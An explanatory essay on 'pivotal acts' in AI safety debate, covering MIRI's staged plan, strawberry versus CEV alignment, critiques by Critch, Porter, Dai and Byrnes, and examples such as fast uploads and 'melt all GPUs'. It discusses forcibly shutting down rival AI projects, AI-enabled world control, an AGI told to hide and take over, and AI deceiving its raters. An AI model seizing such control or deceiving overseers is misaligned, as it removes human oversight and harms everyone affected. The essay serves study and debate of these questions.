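# Pivotal acts, transhumanist technocracy and the plan to make the world safe for alignment research

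## What is a pivotal act?

A pivotal act is an action that stops anyone from destroying the world with AI and so gives humanity time to learn how to build very advanced AI safely. In most versions, people carry out the act with the help of such an AI. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It belongs to a debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence, which is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or humanity intend. Yudkowsky thinks this is extremely hard and that nobody is on course to finish it in time.

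Even if one developer aligned its AI, that alone would not stop another from building an unaligned one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Building only weak, harmless systems doesn't help. He compared such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but has no effect on the competitor six months behind. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), he said that in the best case a very few actors would have AGI to themselves for three months to two years, and that somebody would have to use that time to keep the world from being destroyed at the end of it. Both figures are his judgement, but the argument holds as long as the lead is short.

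In this debate, a pivotal act is one that ends the acute risk period, the time during which someone who builds AGI could quickly destroy the world with it. The stable period follows and lasts until humanity settles its long-run future.

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about the purpose of the stable period. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. Preservationism is the view that humanity should stay roughly as it is and permanently give up the technologies that would replace or remake it. Technocracy is rule by technical experts, based on their knowledge rather than anyone's consent. It is relevant here because many versions of the pivotal act leave the decision to a small group of specialists. "Transhumanist technocracy" and "Luddite preservationism" are descriptive labels,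 not the names of organised schools, and many of the people described by these labels reject them.

### The definition, and why Yudkowsky guarded it

Yudkowsky explained the term in a 2015 article, *Pivotal act*, on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and alignment that he helped to start. The article now uses it for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long span excludes most of what people do, good or bad, because the effects fade. The events that still matter after that long are those that decide whether anyone survives and what sort of future they get. An existential catastrophe is an event that makes a large negative difference over the same span, and the article's usual example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. If robotic cars all malfunctioned at once and ran down pedestrians in many places, that would be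 horrible, but humanity would recover, so it would be neither a pivotal act nor an existential catastrophe.

The article introduces "pivotal act" as a guarded term. A companion article, *Guarded definition*, explains that a term is guarded when someone expects pressure to stretch a concept, reserves a word for the narrow version, and asks everyone else not to broaden it. Stretching the word then counts as "an unusually strong discourtesy". In the companion article's example, a researcher called Alice argues that shoppers choosing food are a case of natural selection, since people are natural objects and they are selecting, and that a programme in evolutionary biology should therefore fund her study of supermarkets. If the biologists switch to "ecologically natural selection" to exclude her work, she shouldn't stretch that term too.

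Grants were also part of the pressure that worried Yudkowsky. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers money for "AI safety". A researcher knows she can finish a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots, or on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker, but she doesn't know whether she can make something smarter than herself safe. So she is tempted to argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries are worse at preventing an AI arms race. Every step might be true, but Yudkowsky objects in Arbital that economic growth has so many inputs that one more hardly changes the final outcome. He calls this a bait and switch, because the risk of extinction attracts money that then pays for work academics would have done anyway.

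He applied the same test to a device much closer to his own interests, a hypothetical AI so tightly confined that it can only produce proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems that its operators picked beforehand. After a machine checks each proof, the operators discard it, so they learn only that the theorem is provable. This would advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment, but it still isn't pivotal, because nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would change the situation. If somebody thought of one, he added, MIRI would make the device a research priority. He told Ngo much the same in 2021 about an AI that only proves theorems.

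Not everyone agreed that the term's narrow meaning should be guarded. One reader objected that rudeness depends on wide social agreement, so a few people can't make something rude by writing an article. Raemon's *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, defends the narrow meaning, but a commenter there blamed the choice of words. The commenter argued that "pivotal act" sounds like something a journalist might say, so people will use it loosely, and that a dull term such as "gigayear benefit" would have needed less protection. This seems right, and the term's later history supports it.

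### The deck of cards

Arbital uses voice assistants as an example of something that isn't pivotal, because building one doesn't prevent anyone from building a general AI afterwards. This holds even if, as is commonly argued, companies will build voice assistants because consumers want those rather than general AIs.

The arrival of superintelligence can be modelled as dealing from a deck with a few aces and many other cards. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they don't. Someone deals until an ace comes up or another card stops the deal. If the deck is well shuffled, with *r* red and *b* black aces, and nothing stops the deal, the chance that the first ace is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). This chance doesn't depend on the number of ordinary cards or the speed of the deal, so making more chess programs or voice assistants doesn't count as a pivotal act, and neither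 does dealing one per cent faster or slower.

Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market are all ordinary cards in this sense. Yudkowsky is not belittling these achievements. A cure for cancer would be wonderful, but it would not bring the alignment problem any closer to being solved.

A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though nobody has won yet. The card stands for an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, but each calendar day would give them about 27 years of work. By default, the researchers would be racing everybody else at equal speed.

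Yudkowsky calls a card that raises the share of red aces from 50% to 51% "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Readers are likely to object to this, with some reason, because cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, in expectation, about 80 million of the people now alive, before counting future generations. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that value, but he claims that such a card doesn't change what kind of game it is or what determines who wins. He also doesn't say where between 51% and 90% the line falls, and he concedes that sorting acts this way would be unnecessary if anybody could put solid numbers on their effects. The word "pivotal" is therefore best read as a way to choose what to work on when those numbers are missing, rather than as a measure of how much good an act does.

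A commenter under Raemon's post thought the concept still does harm, because it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and pushes people towards heroics. He pointed out that engineers make nuclear power plants safe mostly through many layers of modest protection. Raemon replied that anyone who dislikes the concept should stop using it rather than water it down. He also thought it worth keeping the requirement that a plan, alone or together with others, be enough to leave the acute risk period, which many plans that sound helpful don't meet.

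Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as borderline, along with a widely used gene therapy that would bring everyone up to at least the equivalent of an IQ of 120. The list doesn't give reasons, but for world government the reason may be that it would only delay the danger. Such a government could hold back dangerous technologies for as long as it lasted and its inspectors did their job, but it would still be possible to develop them.

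One more card, a joker, permanently prevents any ace from coming up. Yudkowsky calls it astronomically significant but not necessarily good. It rules out the red aces along with the black ones. To a preservationist who wants no superintelligence of any kind, it may be the best card in the deck. A self-described transhumanist commenting on Raemon's post wrote that he would regard locking in humanity's current, flawed understanding of the good as a massive existential catastrophe. A pivotal act must by definition make a large *positive* difference, so people with different ideas of a good future will disagree about whether the joker is one.

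### How the meaning changed

Until November 2021, the word "pivotal" covered disasters too. The article's older text defined a pivotal event as one that settled "a win or loss" or drastically changed the odds of either, and it listed both an unaligned AI taking over the universe and a large improvement in human intelligence. This made conversations confusing. Destroying the world looks far easier than saving it, so the answer to "What is the easiest pivotal act?" depended on whether destruction counted. Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good cases, but few people used it. On 16 November 2021, a day after his conversation with Ngo went online, an editor changed the article with Yudkowsky's agreement. Since then, "pivotal" has meant the good events, "existential catastrophe" the bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" both together.

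Raemon recalls that he only began to hear people discuss the term "pivotal act" in 2020, and that it spread quickly after MIRI released its 2021 conversations. He thinks most people picked it up from context and never read the definition. In that context, Yudkowsky was talking about the first developers of AGI. His usual example was an AI that destroys the world's AI chips, which he offered to indicate how much power was needed, not as a plan.

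In a looser sense that came from that context, a pivotal act is the forcible shutdown of rival AI projects. Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) criticizes this version of the idea. Critch, an AI researcher, describes people who want a team with an aligned AGI to "forcibly (even if nonviolently) shut down all other AGI projects", and says he has met at least a dozen who were not joking. By "forcibly" he means methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or norms of public communication. His examples include hacking into competitors' computers and wiping their data, tiny robots that seek out and wreck hardware without directly harming anyone, AI-generated mass media campaigns that get a competitor closed down by legal means, and threats. He argues against the intention to do such things, which he thinks is harmful in itself. He contrasts a pivotal act with a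 pivotal process, in which many institutions reach the same outcome through many actions.

The strict definition doesn't mention force or require an AI. The first potential pivotal act on Arbital's list is raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive now. AISafety.info's *What are “pivotal acts”?*, however, reports that Yudkowsky meant an act that uses powerful AI. The two accounts probably reflect different texts. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly, for the one large task that the first builders must get an AGI to perform before others build an unaligned one. A later edition on MIRI's site replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in those passages, which fits the narrower meaning better.

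The definition also doesn't require a single actor. Johannes C. Mayer jokes in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) that eating ten bananas in sixty seconds would be a pivotal act if it prevented anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AGI. A global institution that effectively regulates AI would also count, though it might be only borderline, as on Arbital, depending on how effective the regulation was. By the same reasoning, an enforced international halt to the development of more capable general AI, which MIRI now argues for, could qualify if it held for long enough. Mayer's most extreme example is an article so clear and so widely shared that nobody who read it could build a misaligned AGI by accident. Prevention would then depend on what millions of readers understood, with no one in charge.

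When a commenter complained that the word "act" implies one action, Mayer replied that any sequence of steps can have a single name. That is true, but it means that "single" rules nothing out, and "act" still suggests a lone hero to anyone who hasn't read the definition. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes a pivotal act as "a single, large world-changing act". Mayer also concedes to people who hear "world takeover" in the term that ensuring nobody builds a misaligned AGI takes a great deal of control over the world, whoever holds it. The definition doesn't mention force, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to satisfy it without force.

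Shutting down the rivals may not be enough for the strict sense either. Raemon objects to people using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter there added that a delay counts if it comes with a way to turn the extra time into a lasting good outcome. A six-year delay would qualify if somebody had a plan that needed six years. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as the work takes, and nobody knows how long that is.

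## Why secure the world before solving alignment?

Before MIRI wanted to buy time, it wanted to build AI itself. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the mission of creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. By its own later account, MIRI hoped to get to smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. It dropped that assumption around 2003 and turned to alignment, but it still expected to build the AI. In a video online by 2011, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that the institute was that somebody.

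He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the AI's goal, meaning that the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI would act on its own judgement, and people in the debate later called it a sovereign. If it worked, it would deal with the danger from other AIs and with the long-run future at once, so nobody would need a stable period between the two.

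MIRI later planned to build a task AGI, a general AI that carries out limited tasks for its operators, instead of a sovereign. The task AGI would only stop others from destroying the world, and people would solve the full problem afterwards. It isn't clear exactly when the plan changed. The term "task AGI" seems to date from 2015. A commenter under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) remembers a deliberate switch around 2016, but isn't confident of the year. In this commenter's account, an AI for science and engineering would stabilise the world, and then a team of people, probably uploaded (copied into computers), would solve the full problem.

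### Eight steps back from a good future

MIRI (2017) laid out the staged plan in a fundraising post, under the heading "Strategic background". It started from the outcome it wanted, asked for the likeliest way that outcome could come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people can do today. The answer has eight steps, and each depends on the one below it:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is, for all sentient beings, and brings it about.
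2. Before that, a stable period gives decision-makers time to gain the knowledge and abilities they need. They might improve their own judgement, or solve alignment for AIs that act with full autonomy.
3. Before the stable period can begin, somebody ends the acute risk period.
4. To end it, they use some technology that reduces the risk.
5. Task AGIs develop that technology by automating a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
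6. To get there, somebody builds a "minimal aligned AGI", which has only the capabilities that the job requires.
7. The builders manage this because they have a technological lead, run a secure and trustworthy project, and understand in detail how their system works.
8. They understand it because leading researchers deliberately steered towards kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align.

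Technical difficulty is only part of the reason to end the danger first. MIRI thought nobody can yet say much with confidence about what a desirable long-run future looks like. Someone who rushed to lock in one idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in carrying it out. Even an AI that followed instructions perfectly wouldn't solve this, because its operators wouldn't know what to ask for. As long as someone might destroy the world within a few years, everybody has to decide in a hurry.

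MIRI believed that several future technologies could end the acute risk period, but its plan called for AGI because it guessed that AGI would arrive first. It didn't name the other technologies. Issa Rice, a reader who asked about them, guessed intelligence enhancement and uploading. If one of these came first, or if governments could end the danger without any new technology, the lower half of the list would be unnecessary. MIRI also mentioned other paths to a good outcome, which it thought less likely but still worth some of the world's resources.

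Choosing the right kind of AGI early matters because the leading developers would have little time to fix a bad choice. MIRI didn't expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them, at least not without several years of delay, and Yudkowsky estimated that the leaders would have two years at most. MIRI wanted developers to be able to explain what all the important computation in their system is for, much as the makers of secure software can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. It also wanted them to reject any change that would make this explanation impossible. The large neural networks that companies now build fall far short of this standard, because training produces their inner workings and developers only partly understand them.

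Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, corrected two misreadings of the list in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. At least two people had taken the eight steps for MIRI's own plan. Bensinger explained that they were what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well. MIRI itself worked on the last step, studying gaps in the theory of reasoning and decision-making, and he wrote that it was not trying to develop AGI.

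MIRI's eight steps could be the most likely way to succeed and still be unlikely to happen. If humanity had a 5% chance of a good outcome, and three of those five percentage points came from the eight steps, the steps would have only a 3% chance of happening. In 2017, MIRI knew of no project that met all its conditions.

In "minimal aligned AGI", "minimal" describes the system's capabilities. At least two people had misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as they could and then deploy. Each extra capability has to be aligned and adds another way for something to go wrong, so developers should make safety their top priority and build the weakest system that can do the job. Bensinger added that building a weak system doesn't justify careless safety work, since a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system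 turns out much smarter than its builders intended.

Rice was also puzzled that MIRI's plan kept gaining stages. It had gone from one (build a sovereign) to two (build a task AGI, then a sovereign), and now perhaps to three, with a minimal aligned AGI before the task AGI. The minimal aligned AGI is probably not a separate stage, because "task" describes what the AI does and "minimal" describes how capable it is, so one AI can be both. But Rice was right that MIRI hadn't explained why it gave up on the single-stage plan.

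In 2018, MIRI began to keep most new results private by default. In December 2020, it reported that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and that senior staff were looking for other plans. Bensinger said that by 2022, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, knew of no research direction promising enough to spend their own time on. Some of the older work was still producing results, but too slowly for how soon they expected AGI. Since 2023, MIRI has focused on arguing for an international halt.

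### Strawberry alignment and CEV alignment

In 2022, LessWrong commenter Mitchell Porter asked Bensinger whether MIRI had failed because it worked on a general theory of alignment instead of CEV. Bensinger answered that focusing on CEV would have left everyone even worse off, and he explained why by distinguishing two grades of alignment.

Strawberry alignment means that people can safely and reliably get an AGI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells though not their molecules, on a particular plate. Nobody can make such strawberries today, so the AGI would need to be very capable, and it would have to finish the job without doing anything terrible. But it would need to know relatively little about human values. CEV alignment means that people can safely and reliably get an AGI to carry out something like CEV, which would require getting human values fully right.

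Bensinger thinks strawberry alignment is vastly easier, and similar in kind and difficulty to what an AI would need to stop humanity from killing itself with other AGIs. He admits it is also more brittle, because the operators have to pick exactly the right tasks and procedures, whereas an AI that shared their values could presumably make up for a bad choice. Knowing how to do it wouldn't end the acute risk period, because somebody would still have to build and use the AI. He guessed that with this knowledge humanity would have at least a 10% chance of surviving and flourishing.

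He puts security first because getting values fully right may take decades of experience with working AGI. The first systems will have bugs and limits, and it would be catastrophic to rush and lock in the wrong future. People may also need the equivalent of centuries of progress on how brains encode morality and how moral reasoning works, though AI and uploaded researchers could make that progress in less time. If the experience has to come from working with AGI, there will be a period when people can build AGI but can't yet align it fully, and something has to keep the world safe until they can.

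One alignment researcher doubted that the strawberry task is easier than CEV. The researcher argued that what an agent wants is a natural concept that probably has a short mathematical description, while "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is not, because "undesirable" covers a great many human preferences. Yudkowsky replied that if humans had a known utility function (a precise ranking of outcomes), nobody would need CEV. Developers have to train an AI while it is still weak enough to be safe, and its values then have to hold when it is dangerously intelligent and faces options that nobody has considered. They also can't check its answers against any direct measurement of what people want, since an AI can fool the people who rate those answers. Yudkowsky judged CEV much harder to train into an AI than corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from its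 operators.

Bensinger conceded more, writing that a task AGI might be harder than CEV in theory, but he couldn't see anyone getting CEV running within a few months or years of the first AGI. He also thought that a nearly correct CEV could be worse than a nearly correct task AGI, because an AI with slightly wrong values might create enormous suffering. The other researcher didn't think this very likely. Another commenter pointed out that "95% correct" can mean two things. If the AI's model of human values is off by 5% everywhere, humanity still gets most of what it wants, but if the model is wildly wrong in 5% of cases, the AI may pursue exactly those cases.

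Bensinger's concession makes his case stronger, because the staged plan depends on people being able to solve strawberry alignment sooner and survive small mistakes in it, not on its being the simpler problem in theory. Solving it sooner seems plausible if AGI is close. The claim about surviving mistakes is less secure, because a task AGI powerful enough to stop everyone else could also do enormous harm.

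### Porter's objection: who holds the power in the meantime?

Porter objected to the plan itself, which he saw as hoping that the first organisation with AGI would use it to take over the world, set up a benevolent interim regime that keeps AGI to itself, and work out later what to do with its power. He preferred to solve the theory of CEV before AGI arrives and spread it widely, so that whoever builds AGI first already knows what to do. He called both hopes utopian, since his own requires flawed people to work out how to use superintelligence safely before it exists, and Bensinger's requires flawed people to use it for a long time without ruining anything.

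He didn't think anyone could hold such a position safely, even the UN Security Council. Destroying one kind of chip wouldn't work forever, because there are other ways to compute. The people in charge would also be tempted to use their AI for purposes other than preventing dangerous AI, and they would become a kind of world government without having solved the problems of government. He thought the decades Bensinger set aside for CEV were just a guess. Promising theoretical work on CEV already existed, AI could help complete it, and he expected people to solve CEV fairly quickly or not at all.

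Bensinger replied that his plan didn't require anyone to wait. If CEV turned out to be easy after the danger had ended, people could use it then. The act would give humanity the option of waiting, which he thought it would desperately need, and he argued that even an optimist about CEV shouldn't mind having that option. He added that rushing to CEV takes just as much control over the world, with less time to decide where to steer, and asked why waiting three more years should be riskier than running CEV with no experience of AGI. In 2022 he thought AGI might well be 8 or 25 years away, and very probably less than 100, so he didn't expect the theory to be ready in time.

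The point about the option is correct but incomplete, because somebody must first carry out the act and then hold the power that comes with it. Bensinger accepted that this brings serious risks and moral hazards, whether a company, a government or a group of governments runs the AI. He thought humanity should face them because the alternative was to give up and die.

A rough calculation shows where the two men differ. Let *a* be the chance that somebody aligns a task AGI and ends the acute risk period with it in time. Let *h* be the chance that those in charge then keep the world safe, without abusing their power or making an irreversible mistake, until CEV is ready. Let *w* be the chance that CEV works after the wait, and *r* the chance that people solve CEV before AGI arrives and the first builder uses it correctly. If these are the only two routes, the staged plan is better when

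*a* × *h* × *w* > *r*.

With invented values of 20%, 50% and 80%, the left side is 8%. The staged plan is then the better choice if *r* is 5% and the worse one if *r* is 10%. Bensinger thinks *r* is tiny, because CEV is very hard and AGI is near. Porter thinks *r* is reasonably large and *h* is small. Bensinger suggested that they disagreed only about how hard CEV is, but Porter replied that he also disagreed about whether anyone could stop the world. Porter thought the world was already as stable as it would ever be.

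The two disagreements need different evidence. Progress on the theory of values would bear on *r*, but it would be little evidence of whether people with a decisive advantage can be trusted to hold back for years. Alignment researchers have no special expertise on the second question. Someone who thinks both numbers are small has little reason to favor either plan, which is roughly Wei Dai's position.

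### Wei Dai's criticism

Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, has argued against MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he gives five reasons why the plan as it stood around 2013 was a bad one *even if* alignment had turned out to be easy:

- MIRI relied on its own metaethics (its theory of what moral claims are), which was new or controversial philosophy.
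- A small team couldn't have found all the hidden safety problems in time.
- Success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world.
- Most people wouldn't have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it.
- The plan predictably encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention.

Hidden problems put a small team in a dilemma. A cautious team will never be confident enough to launch the AI, which makes the plan pointless, and launching without that confidence would be reckless. One commenter answered that the team could check its solution many times and build nothing if it didn't have one. Dai replied that in cryptography, algorithms with published security proofs have turned out to be insecure because an assumption in the proof was wrong, even though the whole field had years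 to look for mistakes. Cryptography is much better understood than alignment, and a team that needs speed and secrecy can't get that kind of review.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment he described as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocate. As he understood it, MIRI's supporters had always said that this was a very bad plan and that every other plan was worse, so listing its faults did not answer them. He argued that someone will eventually build superintelligence, and that a large international project would also have unsettled philosophy, hidden problems, and a few people in a position to seize power. He also rejected the charge about the race. He thought Yudkowsky's talks and introductions may have helped DeepMind get started, but MIRI could have warned people publicly without planning to build superintelligence, and vice versa. He doubted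 that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI to it.

He seems right that the plan should be compared with an alternative. Dai proposes delaying AI and first raising human intelligence, for instance through embryo selection, so that more capable people can work on the problem. Byrnes expects more geniuses to speed up dangerous AI research along with safety research, which would leave the world in the same position sooner. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can delay AI for the decades it takes children to grow up.

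People who were close to MIRI disagree about how far it meant to act on these ideas itself. Dai first wrote that MIRI planned to build an AI "to take over the world", but changed the wording after others objected. One objector recalled that for most of a decade MIRI's researchers had mainly tried to make technical progress, build up a research field and improve the judgement of decision-makers. MIRI's 2013 bylaws fit both accounts, since they list research and advice first and then allow MIRI to build a smarter-than-human AI "as necessary".

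The dispute came up again in 2026, when Dai complained that a new retrospective on the alignment field paid too little attention to how bad people are at strategy, MIRI included. He wrote that MIRI had spent years planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. The retrospective's writer asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai cited the earlier plan, the lack of any clear retraction, and what Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him about its efforts to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. Taylor's account is second-hand, and it is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's statement that MIRI wasn't trying to develop AGI. Dai guesses that different people at MIRI had different intentions.

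The writer also defended the old plan because its first step, understanding the theory of intelligent agents, stalled without causing harm. Dai had already drawn a less comforting lesson from the same facts in 2025. He wrote that it was lucky MIRI's ideas fell far short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world.

Most of these arguments also apply to a task AGI. Dai would put less weight on metaethics, since a task AGI needs less of it, and more on the problem that he knows of no good task to give it. He expects that if an AI destroyed the world's AI chips, people would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. Dai thinks the act Yudkowsky really has in mind has similar problems, but wasn't sure he was free to describe it.

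## Which acts could qualify?

Dai wrote that he knew of no good task for a task AGI. Yudkowsky's list on Arbital has four candidates: raising human intelligence far beyond its present limits, uploading people, preventing hostile superintelligences from coming into existence, and developing nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) that leads directly to one of the other three. Later writers often add AI that does alignment research much faster than people can.

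Only preventing hostile superintelligences would stop a careless developer. The other acts would make careful people more capable or give them more time to think, without changing what everyone else does.

### Smarter people

Strong enhancement is the only act on the list that doesn't presuppose AI, but its threshold is high. Arbital doesn't count an expensive method that adds the equivalent of five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very smart. Only about 9% of people have an IQ of 120 or more today, so the borderline gene therapy would greatly increase the number of capable people, but it wouldn't make anyone smarter than today's smartest people. Yudkowsky seems to think alignment needs researchers better than any alive today, rather than more good ones.

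Without AI, this would be slow. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that selecting embryos for cognitive ability over a few generations could produce much smarter people within a century or two. Efforts so far are small. A $20,000 grant funded an open-source tool for predicting intelligence from DNA, and the funder expected the predictions to be almost unrelated to people's real IQ even if the project went perfectly.

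Enhancing human intelligence also wouldn't stop anyone from building dangerous AI, and enhanced children would need time to grow up. It therefore works best as the second half of a plan that begins with a long delay in AI development, which is roughly how MIRI's supporters now talk about it. Many transhumanists also want enhancement for its own sake.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

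In Yudkowsky's upload example, an AI can design nanotechnology, but its builders have barred it from modelling human minds in much detail. The operators ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs the copies at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI has to design the device without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then scan fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal.

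In one calendar year, the copies do 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years of work. Each copy lives through 10,000 years in that time, or about 27 years per day. Even if the leading developer is only three months ahead, the low end of Yudkowsky's estimate, each copy gets 2,500 years.

How long each researcher has matters more than the total number of researcher-years. Half a million ordinary researchers would also do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a year, but none of them could spend forty years on a theory, discover that it was wrong, and start again. Yudkowsky stresses that the copies could work one step after another, without hurry, and check everything.

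Experiments limit this advantage. The copies think faster, but the world outside doesn't speed up, so a training run that takes a month would last more than 800 years for them. Suppose that a share *e* of the work, measured at normal speed, consists of waiting for results from outside. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*) / 10,000).

The factor is 10,000 if *e* is zero, about 99 if it is 1%, and about 10 if it is 10%. The example is therefore strongest if alignment is mostly a problem of theory. If Bensinger is right that people may need decades of experience with working AGI, fifty very fast researchers would spend most of their time waiting, unless they could run their experiments on equally fast computers.

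The copies might also fail because the problem is too hard for them. Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal anyway, because the researchers would no longer have to hurry. The proof machine would be one small input to mathematics among many, but the copies would be the only uploads in existence. He thinks they could plausibly determine, by themselves, whether the future has nearly all of its possible value or almost none.

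This seems a fair use of the definition, which requires a drastic improvement in the odds, not a guarantee. But uploading doesn't end the acute risk period, because rivals keep working and the copies have to finish before any of them does. One commenter on LessWrong described how this might go without physically interfering with anyone. An aligned AGI would help create fast uploads, the uploads would build an AI that carries out CEV, and that AI would try to persuade the world to stop, without deception or manipulation. It would intervene only if someone was about to destroy the world. The commenter called this a big ask and now prefers international bans and human enhancement to acts that use AI.

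The plan could also fail if technologies arrive in the wrong order. Computers that can run human minds at great speed can probably also run AI that is better than human, since a copied brain only sets a lower limit on what such computers can do. A team would have to develop uploads before anyone builds such AI, and perhaps keep the necessary hardware to itself.

Research towards whole brain emulation creates another hazard, because it could produce AGI loosely based on the brain by accident. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguished this kind of AGI from both AGI built from scratch and emulation of a whole brain. A good copy of a trustworthy person should keep that person's values, but an AI that borrows only the brain's learning methods might not have them. Yudkowsky lists as an existential catastrophe a scenario in which a detailed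 brain scan reveals how the brain's main algorithms work, and somebody soon uses them to build an unaligned AI.

The copies also might not stay trustworthy. One critic argued that people are fairly safe to one another now because differences in power between them are limited, and that even the nicest person could destroy everyone by accident after becoming superintelligent and running for millions of subjective years. At 10,000 times normal speed, a million years would take a century. But nobody knows how even one year at that speed would affect a mind, since each copy would experience 10,000 years, about twice the length of recorded history.

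### "Melt all GPUs"

Even if alignment were completely solved, it might still be necessary to stop people directly. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes the danger from AGIs that do what their owners want. If nobody carries out a pivotal act, more and more people get AGIs that can improve themselves, until someone tells one to hide, grow stronger and take over.

In Arbital's entry for direct prevention, a task AGI would stop all hostile superintelligences from arising, and "in the nice case" it would do so only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. The entry doesn't describe a method. Yudkowsky's usual example is "melt all GPUs", or "burn all GPUs" in *AGI Ruin*. An AGI would build tiny self-replicating machines that find and destroy the world's GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that developers use to train most large AI systems.

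He calls melting the GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power it would take to prevent somebody else from destroying the world within six months or three years, which implies that a weaker act would be enough. He admits that if no weaker act would work, he could no longer deny advocating this one.

He objects to actually doing it on technical grounds. The machines would have to operate in the open, in an enormously complicated environment, without harming people or vital infrastructure, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He says he has another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he hasn't published it. In the notes to the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he asked people who repeat his examples to describe them as hypotheticals he sketched in a conversation, not as his main scenario.

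The example of melting GPUs also shows how far a pivotal act would lie outside accepted politics. Yudkowsky wrote that this was true of every pivotal use of AGI he knew of, and that he expected it to stay true. If the example outrages someone, he can answer that he doesn't propose it. One reader asked whether this answer had ever reassured anybody, since Yudkowsky was also telling them that he favoured something similarly extreme. Another reader did find it reassuring, because it made clear that the discussion was theoretical. The first reader is more persuasive, because the disclaimer rules out only one method, and most people would object to a private group using overwhelming force on everyone else, whatever the method.

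Critics also doubt that melting the chips would be enough. Besides making new GPUs, as Dai expects, people could design chips that the machines don't detect as GPUs, or train AI more slowly on ordinary processors. Yudkowsky's own reasoning in *AGI Ruin* supports them. He argues that restraint by the most powerful developers only postpones the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. Destroying chips once would set back the hardware while leaving the algorithms intact.

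To last, the act would have to include permanent enforcement. Yudkowsky pointed out that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. But one critic objected that a team with that ability would be close to a world government. It would need to remain one for as long as alignment took. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't see any current owner of a leading AI company, or its local government, knowingly agreeing to a pivotal act. He thought this problem looked much less impossible than alignment, but he didn't know how to solve it.

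Nanotechnology appears in both the upload example and the GPU example, but Arbital counts it only as a means. It qualifies if its operators have a direct route from it to enhancement, uploading or prevention. Using it to make better materials would change the economy without making anyone safer from AI. The AI needed to develop nanotechnology would itself be dangerous. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concludes that safely performing a pivotal act with an AGI that can do science and engineering would very likely require substantial breakthroughs in alignment. People also disagree about whether a weaker, safer AI could do any of these jobs.

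### Letting AI do the alignment research

AI that speeds up alignment research might look like a cheaper version of the fifty uploads. The difficulty is that the same AI can usually speed up everyone else's work on AGI. Suppose that at today's pace alignment would take *A* years and somebody would build a dangerous AGI in *C* years. If AI makes alignment research *a* times faster and the development of AGI *c* times faster, alignment comes first only if

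*a* / *c* > *A* / *C*.

Suppose alignment would take 40 years and AGI 8. To finish first, alignment research would have to speed up more than five times as much as the rest of the field. Making both ten times faster would not help, since alignment would then take four years and AGI less than one. The uploads avoid this problem because only one team has them.

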